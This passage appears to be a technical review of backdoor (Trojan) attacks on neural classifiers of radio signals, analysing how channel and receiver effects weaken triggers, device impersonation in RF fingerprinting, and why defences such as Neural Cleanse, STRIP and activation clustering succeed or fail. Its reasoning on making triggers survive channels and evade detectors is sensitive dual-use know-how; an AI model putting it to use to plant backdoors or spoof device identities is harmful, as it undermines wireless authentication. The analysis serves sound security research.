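If a trigger makes the classifier assign every signal to one of K equally common devices, 1/K of the signals actually come from that device and count as correct, so the error rate cannot exceed 1 − 1/K. This limit is 93.75% for 16 devices and 90% for ten. Several results are close to these limits, so the triggers may work almost perfectly, but a classifier that guessed at random would have the same error rate. Zhao and colleagues treat a 90% error rate among ten devices as a complete breakdown, which is fair if the aim is disruption. For impersonation, it also matters how consistently each trigger leads to the same device, which the error rate does not measure.

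Some of the errors are also unrelated to the trigger. On ORACLE, the weakest model with the Trojan identified only 55.7% of clean signals correctly. On CORES, every model identified at least 95% correctly, so the high error rates there are much better evidence of the trigger's effect.

The choice of lists affected the variety of devices more than it affected the error rate. When the group replaced its lists with non-orthogonal ones from an earlier attack on language models, the triggers reached fewer devices in most cases, sometimes only two. Making the lists very small (A = 0.01) had a similar effect, presumably because the classifier could hardly distinguish them. Among transformers with 0.6, 1.3 and 2.3 million parameters, only the smallest became less responsive as the number of triggers grew. The Trojan survived partial retraining on clean data in most tests.

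The extended version, published in April 2026, adds an experiment in an office. Zhao and colleagues recorded five LoRa devices at three positions and found that the attack worked at all three. At the closest position, clean accuracy was higher and the attack was less successful, which they attribute to the clearer signal. However, they describe the attacker injecting the trigger into the I/Q data and do not report transmitting it. The trigger apparently never went through the channel, so moving the devices changed only the signals that carried it.

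### The hidden attack on authentication

Huang, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack*, apply their clean-label method to physical-layer authentication, which supplements passwords or keys by checking a device's identity from its signal. The trigger again stays out of the training data, but the classes are devices instead of modulation schemes. They report a significant drop in identification accuracy on triggered signals, instead of a success rate for one target class. This is weaker evidence of impersonation, because a misidentified signal may not have received the label the attacker wanted.

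Hiding the change may be harder in this task than in modulation classification. BPSK and 8PSK differ too much for a tiny change to turn one into the other, whereas two transmitters of the same model may differ very little. A change that moves the network's features towards another device could therefore be as large as the fingerprint itself.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, report that a backdoor attack by Huang and colleagues, presumably this one, had a success rate of nearly 100%. They say it assumes that the attacker knows the network's structure and parameters, that the devices send fixed packets, and that the test includes no noise or multipath. The result therefore belongs with the other evidence on inserted triggers.

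### Devices mistaken for each other without a Trojan

An emitter classifier can consistently mistake one device for another even if nobody has tampered with it. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* calls this behaviour a backdoor. It found that, after conditions changed, a network mistook one device for another specific device 98.71% of the time. The experiment used four authorised software radios, an access point and an attacker's radio about two metres from the access point, with no direct line of sight between any transmitter and receiver.

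The experimenters attributed the confusion between devices to the network's failure to generalise rather than to similar channels, because the correlations between the devices' channels were well below 0.5. When all the radios repeatedly sent the same frame, the network remained accurate at other times and places. The experimenters do not take this as proof that it had learned pure fingerprints, because it may also have used features of the location and of the transmitted signal. They also report that rejecting uncertain classifications did not protect well enough against impersonation.

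This is not a Trojan, because it involves no poisoning or trigger, and the attacker cannot choose in advance which device to pass as. But it can inflate a Trojan's measured success rate. If someone tested a trigger on that network, with the confused device as the source and the device it resembled as the target, the attack success rate would be 98.71% even if the trigger did nothing. A Trojan test under changed conditions therefore needs to report how often the same signals receive the target label without the trigger.

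The network had four outputs, one for each authorised device, and none for unknown devices. Without a further check, such a network labels every signal as one of the authorised devices, even if the signal comes from a radio it has never received before. The reported impersonation rate of 95.96% presumably reflects a stricter test than whether a signal was labelled as any authorised device. An intruder who can use any authorised identity may have little need for a Trojan, which is more useful to one who needs a particular identity.

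### Imitating a chosen device with a colluding receiver

An attacker may be able to impersonate a chosen device without tampering with the training data. Xu and colleagues describe an attack that uses a second receiver, which can pick up signals from both the target device and the attacker. It runs the same feature extraction and classifier as the victim's receiver and sends the attacker feedback on how the two signals differ. The attacker trains a variational autoencoder to generate signals that reduce the difference, repeating this until the second receiver's classifier identifies the forged signal as the target's. The attacker does not have to measure their own transmitter's flaws, because the signal reaching the second receiver already includes their effects.

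The method relies on a fingerprint that looks the same at two receivers in different places. Xu and colleagues use the logarithm of the power spectrum,

log P(ω) = log(1/T) + 2 log|F(ω)| + 2 log|H(ω)|,

where T is the duration of the recording, F is the spectrum of the signal with the transmitter's distortions, and H is the effect of the channel. They subtract the average of log P and write the result without H. If the average is over frequencies, this is exact only when the channel weakens every frequency equally. Multipath weakens some frequencies more than others, so some of the channel's effect should remain in the feature. Xu and colleagues nevertheless report a success rate that generally stays above 95% in simulations with noise, multipath and Doppler shift.

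This attack is not a Trojan either, because the victim's network learns no hidden rule and the forged signal works by resembling the target's. But it achieves much the same result, and it lets the attacker choose the device, unlike the attack on pre-trained models. The attacker needs an accomplice within range of the target, a way to copy that particular device, and knowledge of the victim's classifier or a good substitute for it. A Trojan instead requires access to the training data or the model. Once the Trojan is in place, the same trigger could in principle work from many transmitters, and the attacker would not need to record or imitate the target.

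An attacker who can record the target device could try to imitate it instead of using a Trojan. Imitation is better tested, since Albousayri and Hamdaoui have already tried it over real radio links. A Trojan would be more useful if the target rarely transmitted, or if the attacker wanted several transmitters to share one false identity.

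## What the channel and the receiver do to a trigger

A transmitted trigger reaches the classifier only after the channel and the receiver have altered it. A common model of the received samples is

r[n] = g e^(j(φ + 2πf₀n/f_s)) Σ_l h_l s[n − d_l] + w[n].

Here s is the transmitted waveform, which equals x + t when a transmitter adds a trigger t to its own signal x. The wave arrives by several paths, and path l has strength h_l and delay d_l. The gain g scales the combined signal, and the phase φ rotates it. The two radios' oscillators differ in frequency by f₀, f_s is the sampling rate, and w is noise. Salmi and Bogucka simulate the paths, the phase and the noise, but not the frequency offset.

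Each of these effects resembles some possible trigger.

| Term | Effect on the signal | Trigger it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, g | Changes the overall level | A louder or quieter signal |
| Phase, φ | Rotates the constellation by a fixed angle | The 2019 rotation |
| Frequency offset, f₀ | Makes the constellation spin steadily | A small shift in carrier frequency |
| Paths, h_l and d_l | Filter the signal and add echoes | A fixed filter or an artificial echo |
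| Noise, w | Scatters the points | A weak random pattern |

A network can hardly learn a trigger that only changes the signal in ways the channel already does, because untriggered signals show the same change. Receivers also correct for channel effects, which may remove the trigger as well.

Gain is the simplest case. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026), a study of ship transponders, scales every signal to the same average power so that the network cannot use received power as a feature. The scaling removes a trigger that only changes the level, but it preserves the ratio between a signal and a trigger sent with it. An attacker who adds a trigger to someone else's signal cannot rely on a fixed ratio, because in free space the same trigger sent from ten times the distance arrives 20 dB weaker.

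### A limit on rotation triggers

The phase φ depends on the oscillators and on the exact distance between the antennas. At 2.45 GHz the wavelength is about 12 cm, so moving the transmitter 6 cm farther away rotates the received constellation by about 180 degrees. In TorchSig, a tool for generating radio training data, *CarrierPhaseOffsetSignalTransform* draws the phase from the full circle by default, and its documentation describes a narrower range as "generally unrealistic".

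Suppose, then, that φ takes every value equally often. An attacker who rotates the signal by θ changes the total phase to φ + θ, which also takes every value equally often. Echoes and noise do not upset this equality, so rotated and unrotated signals have exactly the same distribution at the receiver. Any classifier must therefore give them the target label equally often:

P(target label | rotated) = P(target label | unrotated) ≤ 1 − P(correct label | unrotated).

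The left side is the attack success rate, and the last probability is the clean accuracy on the source class. Hence

attack success rate + clean accuracy on the source class ≤ 1.

If a classifier recognises 88% of unrotated 16-QAM signals, for example, it can assign at most 12% of the rotated ones to 8PSK. This limit holds however the classifier is trained, because the argument depends only on the phases that occur in use. Random phases in training also prevent the network from learning the rotation. For 16-QAM, phases spread evenly over a quarter circle are enough, because a 90-degree rotation leaves the grid unchanged.

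The limit loosens when the phases cover a narrower range. If they are spread evenly over R degrees, a rotation by θ degrees moves a share θ/R of the signals outside that range, so the sum of the success rate and the accuracy can reach 1 + θ/R. With phases spread over 60 degrees and a rotation of 30 degrees, the sum could reach 1.5, for example 90% success and 60% accuracy.

In the 2019 results, the network that Davaslioglu and Sagduyu trained misclassified over 90% of rotated 16-QAM signals at 10 dB and recognised at least about 60% of unrotated ones. These two rates sum to at least 1.5, so the phases in their test data cannot have been uniformly random. If the phases were spread evenly over some range, that range was at most twice the rotation angle.

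The known facts about the dataset fit this conclusion. DeepSig describes RadioML 2016.10a as a cleaner and more normalised version of an earlier set, which had moderate oscillator drift and light fading. The fading model in GNU Radio, the software used to generate these datasets, can include a steady line-of-sight path. When that path dominates, the phase stays near one value instead of ranging over the full circle. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu also found that clean accuracy fell from 80% to 52% when they trained on randomly rotated signals, as expected if the network relied on the usual orientation.

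Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's rotation attack depended on a property of the dataset that two independent radios would not normally reproduce. Their statement that the attacker need not know the channel H holds only if H rotates signals by nearly the same angle every time. An easy test would be to try the attack on the signals that O'Shea and colleagues simulated in 2017. It should fail, because they gave each signal a random phase.

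Emitter classifiers allow a small exception. If the attacker rotates the samples before they reach a modulator with I/Q imbalance, the output is

μe^(jθ)s + ν(e^(jθ)s)* = e^(jθ)(μs + νe^(−2jθ)s*).

The factor e^(jθ) combines with the unknown channel phase, but the mirror image s* is rotated by 2θ relative to the signal. A classifier sensitive to the RF fingerprint could in principle detect this rotation. But with an imbalance of ν = 0.01, the mirror image is 40 dB weaker than the signal, so detecting the rotation would require a very clean recording.

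### What phase does to an added pattern

A half-turn of phase multiplies every sample by −1, so a trigger t arrives as −t. If the transmitter added the trigger to its own signal x, then x also arrives as −x. This doesn't help the attacker much when the data are random, because in 8PSK or 16-QAM −x is another valid signal carrying different data, and the classifier receives it with the opposite trigger. In the attack on pre-trained models that uses pairs of opposite triggers, a half-turn would swap the two triggers in each pair.

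A filter matched to the trigger t gives an output proportional to cos φ, where φ is the trigger's offset from the expected phase. This output averages to zero over all phases. If detection required at least half the maximum output, the filter would detect the trigger only within 60 degrees of the expected phase, which is a third of all phases. A second filter, matched to the trigger rotated by 90 degrees, gives an output proportional to sin φ. Because cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, the sum of the squared outputs is the same at every phase, so the two filters together can detect the trigger at any phase. A network can learn this combination, but the poisoned examples need to cover many phases.

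Phase differences within a transmission do not require this extra learning. The product of one sample and the complex conjugate of an earlier one, r[n]r*[n−k], contains the factor e^(jφ)e^(−jφ) = 1, so the unknown phase φ cancels. If the second half of a segment is rotated 30 degrees relative to the first, a constant channel phase does not change that difference.

A frequency offset leaves a factor e^(j2πf₀k/f_s) in the product, which corresponds to a steady drift. A gradual phase change could easily be mistaken for oscillator error, but an abrupt step would still stand out.

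The offset also turns an added pattern while it is arriving, so its later samples no longer match the filter. For a pattern lasting T seconds, the matched filter keeps the share

(sin(πf₀T) / πf₀T)²

of the output power. At a million samples a second, a 64-sample trigger would keep 99% at an offset of 1 kHz, 20% at 10 kHz and nothing at 15.6 kHz. A shorter trigger tolerates larger offsets, but it gives the network fewer samples to combine.

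### A weak trigger beneath a strong signal

Suppose a trigger covers 64 samples, its power is 18 dB below the signal's, and the SNR is 8 dB. Salmi and Bogucka list these values among the settings of their explanation-guided attack, but the calculation is only an illustration. An ideal correlator multiplies each received sample by the complex conjugate of the expected trigger value and adds the 64 products. The trigger's contributions add in phase, while those of the signal and noise add with random phases. The correlator therefore raises the trigger's power relative to the signal and noise by a factor of 64, or 18.06 dB.

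If the signal has a power of 1, the noise has a power of 0.16. Together they have a power of 1.16, or 0.64 dB. After correlation, the trigger's strength relative to this interference is

−18 + 18.06 − 0.64 = −0.58 dB.

The trigger is still slightly weaker than the interference, and 86% of the interference is the signal itself. If the signal behaves like Gaussian noise, as OFDM roughly does, a correlator that knew the phase and timing could detect about 75% of triggered signals while wrongly flagging about 25% of clean ones. If it knew only the timing, it would detect about 63% and wrongly flag about 37%.

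Raising the SNR from 8 to 16 dB improves the correlator's result by only 0.5 dB, which fits the gain of less than one percentage point in Salmi and Bogucka's success rate over that range. At −16 dB, the correlator's result would be about 15 dB worse than at 8 dB, which is another sign that ordinary errors account for much of the success reported at that SNR.

Knowing the signal helps much more. A fingerprinting network trained on a fixed preamble can learn the clean waveform. If the network could subtract that waveform completely, only noise would interfere with the trigger, which would reach about 8 dB. The correlator could then detect 96% of triggered signals with a 4% false-alarm rate. The same trigger may therefore be much easier to learn in emitter identification than in modulation classification.

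The published formula in the explanation-guided attack suggests a far weaker trigger. It divides the trigger by its norm before applying the strength, so the −18 dB setting would apply to the energy of the whole 64-sample window. Each sample would then be about 36 dB below the signal, and the correlator would reach only −18.6 dB. To detect 79% of triggered signals, matching the attack's success rate at 8 dB, the correlator would also have to flag about three quarters of the clean ones. The simulation probably scaled the trigger differently from the formula.

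### Echoes and narrow triggers

Consider a channel with a direct path of amplitude 1 and an echo of amplitude 0.6. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the first path carries

1 / (1 + 0.6²) = 74%

of the trigger's received energy, and the echo carries the other 26%. A network that recognises only the first copy loses 1.3 dB. The trigger in the previous example would fall from −0.6 to −1.9 dB, a modest loss compared with the effect of the signal itself.

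The result can be worse when the echo follows so closely that the two copies overlap. They add to an amplitude of 1.6 at some frequencies and partly cancel at others, leaving 0.4. A trigger concentrated at one of the weak frequencies keeps only 16% of the power it would have without the echo. A signal spread over many frequencies gains 36% in power on average, so the trigger-to-signal ratio falls by 9.3 dB. If the trigger is spread over the same band as the signal, the ratio hardly changes.

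Salmi and Bogucka's explanation-guided trigger may be little more than a small constant offset. Almost all of such an offset's energy lies at one frequency, so its strength would vary greatly from one channel to the next. The amplifier trigger changes about ten isolated samples, which spreads its energy over many frequencies, but each echo adds another set of altered samples at positions that may differ from those the network was trained on.

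### Inside the receiver

*On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (2026) lists gain control, synchronisation, sampling, filtering and equalisation among the steps that shape a fingerprint before a system uses it. An attacker needs to know where in this chain the classifier takes its samples. Han's *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?* (2026) reports that Oligeri and colleagues sampled BPSK signals at five points in a receiver and found that identification performance depended on where they sampled.

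Filtering mainly harms triggers that change rapidly from sample to sample. A signal with eight samples per symbol needs little more than an eighth of the sampled band. A trigger with random values at every sample, such as the starting trigger of Zhao, Tang and colleagues, fills the whole band. If a filter passes a fifth of that band, the trigger loses four fifths of its power, or 7 dB. The transmitter's own filter may already have removed that power.

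The receiver rarely samples the wave at exactly the moments the attacker assumed. The wavelet-style change described earlier, for example, adds d to one sample and subtracts it from the next. If the sampling moments fall halfway between the original ones, linear interpolation (averaging neighbouring samples) turns d, −d into d/2, 0, −d/2, which has only a quarter of the energy. A better interpolation method would preserve more, but changes this fast often lie near the edge of the band, where filters cut them.

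Automatic gain control cancels slow changes in signal strength. It would weaken a trigger that raises the amplitude gradually, but it usually reacts too slowly to affect a trigger that alters only a few isolated samples.

An equaliser's effect on a trigger depends on where the trigger lies. At each frequency, the receiver divides the received preamble by the known preamble to estimate the channel H, then divides the transmission by that estimate. If the trigger T is added to the data X that follow the preamble, the result is H(X + T)/H = X + T, so equalisation restores the trigger's original shape.

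If the trigger T is in the preamble P, it becomes part of the receiver's channel estimate, which is then H(P + T)/P instead of H. Dividing the received preamble by this estimate gives exactly P, which removes the trigger. The same division applies an unintended filter to the data X, which become X/(1 + T/P). A trigger from a separate transmitter passes through its own channel H_a, so equalisation leaves H_aT/H, which can be much stronger or weaker than T.

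Some triggers never reach the classifier because the receiver removes them. The system in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrects the frequency offset of each LoRa packet, which would remove a frequency-shift trigger, and keeps only the preamble, which would remove a trigger placed in the message. The ship-transponder study keeps the central 512 samples of each transmission, so a trigger at the very beginning would not reach the network.

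If the receiver cuts a long recording into consecutive segments of 128 samples, a 40-sample trigger crosses a boundary about 30% of the time and otherwise appears at any of 89 positions within a segment. A convolutional layer handles this variation fairly well because it applies the same filters at every position, but a fully connected layer has separate weights for each position.

### Fingerprint accuracy across receivers and days

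In *WiSig*, Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric (2021) trained a network to identify ten Wi-Fi transmitters from signals recorded on one day. Accuracy was 99% on the receiver used for training but fell below 33% on five other receivers, even though the signals had been equalised to reduce the effect of the channel. Random guessing would give 10%.

Training on more receivers helped, but improvement was small beyond about 20. Average accuracy on the receivers used in training fell slightly but stayed above 95%. *MobRFFI* (2025) notes that the WiSig recordings do not capture one transmitter at several receivers simultaneously. Some of the drop may therefore come from differences in location or time that equalisation did not remove, rather than from the receivers' hardware.

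*Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025), a survey, reports a simulation in which accuracy drops by up to 20% when only the receiver's I/Q imbalance differs between training and testing. This is much smaller than the drop in the WiSig experiment, although the classifiers differ. *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) compares methods across twenty software radios and finds that methods using raw I/Q samples perform much worse on some receivers than methods using spectrograms. Its explanation is that the channel's effect is hard to separate from raw samples.

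Accuracy also depends on the day of recording. Hanna and colleagues identified six transmitters with over 99% accuracy when the training and test signals came from the same half-second recordings, but accuracy fell on signals recorded a few weeks later. Training on signals from several days and equalising the signals both reduced this drop, though a small one remained. For one transmitter and receiver, the estimated channel differed clearly between two recordings a week apart, probably because people had moved objects in the room.

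A change of frequency can be just as damaging. Han cites work by Gutierrez del Arroyo, Borghetti and Temple (2022) in which a classifier trained on one frequency channel fell to near-random accuracy on a distant one. Accuracy recovered only when the training data covered several channels. Han also studied 122 radios of the same model and found strong differences between them, but could not separate the effects of the hardware from those of the conditions in each radio's recording session.

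These experiments measure the loss of fingerprints and do not test triggers. A trigger can be much stronger than the hardware distortions that form a fingerprint, so it might survive a change that makes devices unrecognisable. However, the same network identifies devices and responds to the trigger. If a new receiver changes the network's internal features enough that it confuses ordinary devices with one another, the change may also move triggered signals away from the features the network learned to associate with the target label.

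An operator would probably respond to a large loss in accuracy by training on more receivers. If the attacker sent the poisoned signals by radio, each receiver would record the trigger differently, and the network could learn to recognise every version. If the attacker instead inserted the same pattern into every file, the training data would contain no examples of how a receiver changes it.

### Fixed adversarial perturbations as a comparison

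An attacker can compute a universal adversarial perturbation, a single fixed pattern that makes a clean network misclassify many different signals. It resembles a trigger in this respect, but the network has not been trained to respond to it. Ma and colleagues tested such patterns on LoRa fingerprint classifiers under several changes in conditions, using recordings made two metres from the transmitters with a clear line of sight.

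A pattern computed from recordings made in August 2022 remained about as effective on recordings from December and January. At 16 dB below the signal, it caused errors in about 84% of packets. The pattern also transferred between different types of network, although its success rate ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the pair.

Ma and colleagues then considered an attacker who must detect a packet before interfering with it. The LoRa preamble has eight repetitions, each lasting about a millisecond. The attacker uses two of them to synchronise and may lose up to another millisecond to delays, so the perturbation covers only the last five or six. This worked less well than covering the whole preamble, but better than transmitting without synchronisation. Increasing the perturbation's power recovered much of the lost effectiveness.

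In their most demanding test, the attacker had different devices from the victim, a different type of network and only this partial coverage. With the perturbation 18 dB below the signal, the classifier mislabeled 81.7% of packets (80.5% in the paper's conclusion), compared with less than 1% for noise of the same power. Any wrong device counted as a success, so the figure doesn't measure how often the attacker could impersonate a chosen device.

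Ma and colleagues added the perturbation directly to the spectrogram just before classification, after processing designed to cancel channel effects, so it was never transmitted by radio. The change of day therefore affected the packets but not the perturbation, and it is unclear whether any radio waveform would produce the same change in the spectrogram. Ma and colleagues describe this digital attack as a worst case.

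The earlier studies they review have similar limitations. Bao and colleagues recorded signals over a wired connection. Liu and colleagues accounted for fading, but only in simulation and against a classifier with 61% clean accuracy. The best live comparison is still Albousayri and Hamdaoui's impersonation attack, although it did not add a fixed pattern.

### Training a Trojan to tolerate the channel

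A Trojan has an advantage over an adversarial example because the attacker can influence what the network learns. If poisoned examples contain the trigger with many phases, delays and echoes, training can associate all these versions with the target label. The semantic-communication study by Sagduyu and colleagues offers evidence for delays. With x₁ and x₂ as the two legitimate signals and x_t as the attacker's fixed waveform, its receiver picks up

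y = h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + h_t x_t + n.

The coefficient h_t follows a complex Gaussian distribution, but the paper does not say whether each signal gets a new value. If it does, about one trigger in ten arrives at least 10 dB weaker than average, and the high success rate is good evidence that the network learned to tolerate changes in phase and strength. If every signal gets the same value, the experiment did not test that tolerance.

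The results for timing are clearer, but the network's design may explain why a mismatched delay did so much harm. Its label decoder uses fully connected layers, so a shifted trigger is multiplied by different weights. A convolutional classifier of radio signals might need less training on delays, but the experiment does not show how much less.

*A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025) describes an attack in which the channel itself is the trigger. The attacker trains a network through a simulated channel so that it misbehaves under a particular type of fading or at a low SNR. The attacker doesn't need to transmit anything, because a dense city could produce the required fading naturally. But anyone else's signals would activate the Trojan under the same conditions, so this attack is a poor way to disguise one chosen transmitter.

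A more tolerant trigger may need a higher poisoning ratio, because fifty poisoned signals spread over ten delays leave only five examples of each. Each additional version of the trigger also makes it more likely that an ordinary signal will resemble one by accident. Suppose a correlator with unknown phase has a 1% chance of a false alarm at one delay. If it checks ten delays independently, the chance rises to 9.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the attacker must raise the detection threshold by about 50% in power, or 1.8 dB, and probably send a stronger trigger.

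A victim who trains the classifier to handle difficult channels may also make the trigger more robust to them. Training software often adds random phases, delays and echoes to every example. If it also adds them to poisoned signals and keeps their false labels, the network learns to recognise the trigger under those conditions. A trigger that rotates the signal's phase is an exception, because random phases make the rotated signals indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

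## Detecting and removing Trojans in signal classifiers

Tests on ordinary signals do not reveal a Trojan, so a defender has to examine the training data, the trained network or each incoming signal. Most of the methods researchers have tried on radio classifiers were designed for images, and several of the tests were run by researchers trying to show that their own new attack evades detection. They have little reason to tune a defence carefully, so its failure in such a test is weaker evidence against the defence than it may appear.

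### Outliers among the activations

A poisoned network can label a genuine 8PSK signal as 8PSK because of its constellation, and a 16-QAM signal as 8PSK because it contains the trigger. The two signals may therefore produce different activations (the numbers that the last hidden layer passes to the output layer).

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu looked for such differences with the median absolute deviation,

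MAD = median(|X_i − X̂|),

where X_i is the value for data point i and X̂ is the median of all the values. The anomaly index of a point is

|X_i − X̂| / (1.4826 MAD).

The constant 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data are normally distributed. A few extreme values would inflate an ordinary standard deviation, making them harder to detect, but they hardly change the MAD.

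The method worked poorly when the attacker altered few signals. At an SNR of 10 dB, the MAD grew with the number of poisoned signals, but with only 48 per label, clean and poisoned signals did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The image study that introduced this defence poisoned 10% to 20% of its training data.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu wrongly treat an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the point is an outlier. About 5% of ordinary values exceed that threshold by chance. Suppose the label 8PSK covers 800 genuine segments and 48 altered ones. About 36 genuine segments would exceed the threshold, so even if all 48 altered segments did too, more than two in five alarms would be false.

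### Separating clean and poisoned signals

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu had more success with a second method, which starts by drawing the activations as points on a two- or three-dimensional map. Their tool for this, t-SNE, converts the distances between activations x_i and x_j into probabilities of being neighbours:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²).

It averages the two directions to get p_ij and computes a similar quantity, q_ij, from the positions on the map. It then moves the points to minimise

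Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

This sum is large when neighbours in the original data end up far apart on the map, so minimising it tends to group similar activations. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count for each point.

A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes of points, then separated the clean signals from the poisoned ones. With 80 poisoned signals and a perplexity of 30, it was more than 98% accurate. That is too high to come only from calling every signal clean, though doing so would also give a fairly high accuracy if few signals were poisoned. If a tenth of the signals carried the trigger, a detector with 2% errors would have to catch at least four fifths of them.

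But the support vector machine learned its boundary from signals already marked as clean or poisoned, and Davaslioglu and Sagduyu also tuned its settings. A defender has no such marks, and anyone who had them could simply delete the poisoned signals. The result shows that the two groups are separable in the network's activations, but the method is not a working detector. Standard t-SNE also provides no way to place a new signal on an existing map, so a defender would have to redraw the map, and probably the boundary, for each new batch.

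Activation clustering, a 2018 defence for image classifiers, does not require examples already marked as clean or poisoned. The defender trains the network on the suspect data, collects its activations for all training examples with the same label, reduces their dimensions and divides them into two groups with k-means. K-means repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves each centre to the average of its points. If the label contains poisoned examples, they should form a separate group.

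The silhouette score measures how distinct the groups are. For each point it equals

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other points in its own group and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means well-separated groups. For the amplifier trigger, Salmi and Bogucka obtained a score of about 0.07, so points were typically only about 7% closer to their own group than to the other one. They expected a score above 0.4 for a successful detection.

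However, they clustered test signals, some with the trigger and some without, whereas the original method clusters training examples one label at a time. The test signals come from eleven modulation schemes, and the paper does not mention separating them by label. If k-means received all of them together, it might divide them by modulation, and the low score would then reflect the overlap between modulations more than the trigger.

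### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, introduced in 2019, examines the finished network. For each class t, it searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign all signals to that class. The change consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how much of each sample the pattern replaces. The search minimises

Σ L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ), t) + λ Σ |m_i|,

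where L is the classification loss and λ controls how strongly the search favours a small mask. A Trojan should provide a shortcut to its target class, so that class should need an unusually small mask.

Neural Cleanse compares the mask sizes with the same anomaly index. If five classes needed masks of size 40, 42, 45, 47 and 8, the median would be 42 and the MAD 3. The last class would have an index of 34 / (1.4826 × 3), or 7.6, far above the usual threshold of 2. With only two classes, both sizes are equally far from their median, so the index is always 0.67 for both. Neural Cleanse could therefore never flag a Trojan in a two-class network like those in the 2019 rotation attack and the hidden attack of 2023.

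Zhao, Tang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on their jointly optimised trigger, using all three trigger placements in both modulation classification and transmitter identification. Its anomaly index stayed below 2 in all six cases. This is a fairly demanding test of the defence's assumptions, because the trigger is a fixed pattern at fixed positions, which is what Neural Cleanse searches for.

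One possible explanation is that small patterns can push a signal classifier toward many of its classes even without a Trojan, so the target class doesn't stand out. Ma and colleagues found that a fixed pattern 18 dB weaker than the signal fooled a clean fingerprint classifier most of the time.

A rotation trigger changes a signal x by (e^(jθ) − 1)x, which is different for every signal, so no single pattern can reproduce it. The test of the amplifier trigger poses a similar problem, because each triggered symbol received a pattern picked at random from many. This variety seems to explain the failure of Neural Cleanse better than clipping, which is the explanation Salmi and Bogucka give.

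### Disturbing the signal

STRIP, also from 2019, checks signals while the classifier is in use. It makes many copies of an incoming signal, disturbs each one, usually by mixing in a different clean signal, and classifies the results. It then computes the entropy of the outputs,

H = −Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the weight given to class i. With eleven classes, the entropy ranges from 0, when all the weight is on one class, to 3.46 bits, when the weight is spread evenly. A disturbed clean signal should produce uncertain outputs. If a trigger keeps forcing the same answer despite the disturbance, the entropy should be unusually low.

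Salmi and Bogucka measured an average entropy of 1.83 for clean signals and 1.81 for signals with the amplifier trigger. They reported a detection confidence below 54%, barely better than chance. Zhao, Tang and colleagues also found that the entropies overlapped, but both of their distributions lay mostly between 0 and 0.4.

The two tests seem to have failed for opposite reasons. In the test with entropies near 1.8, the disturbance apparently made the network uncertain about triggered and clean signals alike, presumably because it masked the trigger. In the test with entropies below 0.4, the network seems to have remained confident even about disturbed clean signals, so a trigger could hardly lower the entropy further. A weaker disturbance might have helped in the first case and a stronger one in the second, but neither paper reports trying different strengths.

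This balance is difficult to strike with radio signals because a trigger is usually weaker than the signal it is added to. A bright patch in the corner of a photograph, by contrast, remains visible after another photograph is blended in. In the earlier example of a 64-sample trigger, an ideal correlator brought the trigger to 0.6 dB below the interference. Mixing in a second signal of equal power is supposed to expose the trigger, but it also helps hide it by nearly doubling the interference, which leaves the trigger 3.3 dB below.

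A simpler check, rejecting signals that the classifier labels with low confidence, would be of little use against a Trojan because training pushes the network to give triggered signals the target label with high probability. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* found confidence thresholds insufficient on their own even against intruders without a Trojan.

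### Identical figures for different attacks

In their explanation-guided study, Salmi and Bogucka applied Neural Cleanse, STRIP and activation clustering to their own attack and to two earlier ones. The table also includes figures from their amplifier study.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse index | Entropy gap in STRIP | STRIP detection confidence | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random locations | 1.1 | 0.05 | 60% | 29.3% detected |
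| Orthogonal vectors | 2.6 | 0.8 | 95% | 72.2% detected |
| Explanation-guided window | 0.92 to 1.13 | 0.02 | 54% | 8.15% detected |
| Amplifier trigger | 0.92 to 1.13 | 0.02 | Below 54% | Silhouette score of 0.07 |

The orthogonal-vector trigger is the only one that all three defences caught, which shows that the defences can work on modulation data. According to Salmi and Bogucka, activation clustering had also worked against this trigger in the paper that introduced it.

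The last two rows have the same Neural Cleanse ranges to two decimal places, the same entropy gap and the same 54%, although the two attacks and their simulations differ in almost every respect. The papers do not explain the match, so the two rows should not count as independent results until someone repeats the tests.

The Neural Cleanse range also conflicts with the definition of the index. The amplifier study reports an index between 0.92 and 1.13 for all eleven classes. But with eleven classes, one must have the median mask size and therefore an index of 0, and at least half must have an index of 0.67 or less. The published figures must therefore be something else, perhaps each class's mask size divided by the median. That ratio would be close to 1, but the threshold of 2 would then have no meaning.

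The clustering results lack a false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged 72.2% of all signals at random would also catch 72.2% of the triggered ones. The explanation-guided study doesn't give an SNR for its defence tests, although the attacks' success rates varied greatly with SNR. STRIP can detect a triggered signal only if the trigger works, so a weak attack may escape detection simply because its trigger often fails.

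### Pruning and retraining

A defender who suspects a Trojan can try to remove it without finding the trigger. Fine-pruning is based on the idea that some neurons respond mainly to the trigger. The defender runs clean signals through the network and removes the neurons with the lowest average activation until accuracy on clean signals starts to fall. Brief training on clean data then restores some of the lost accuracy. The method can fail if the same neurons respond to both the trigger and ordinary signals.

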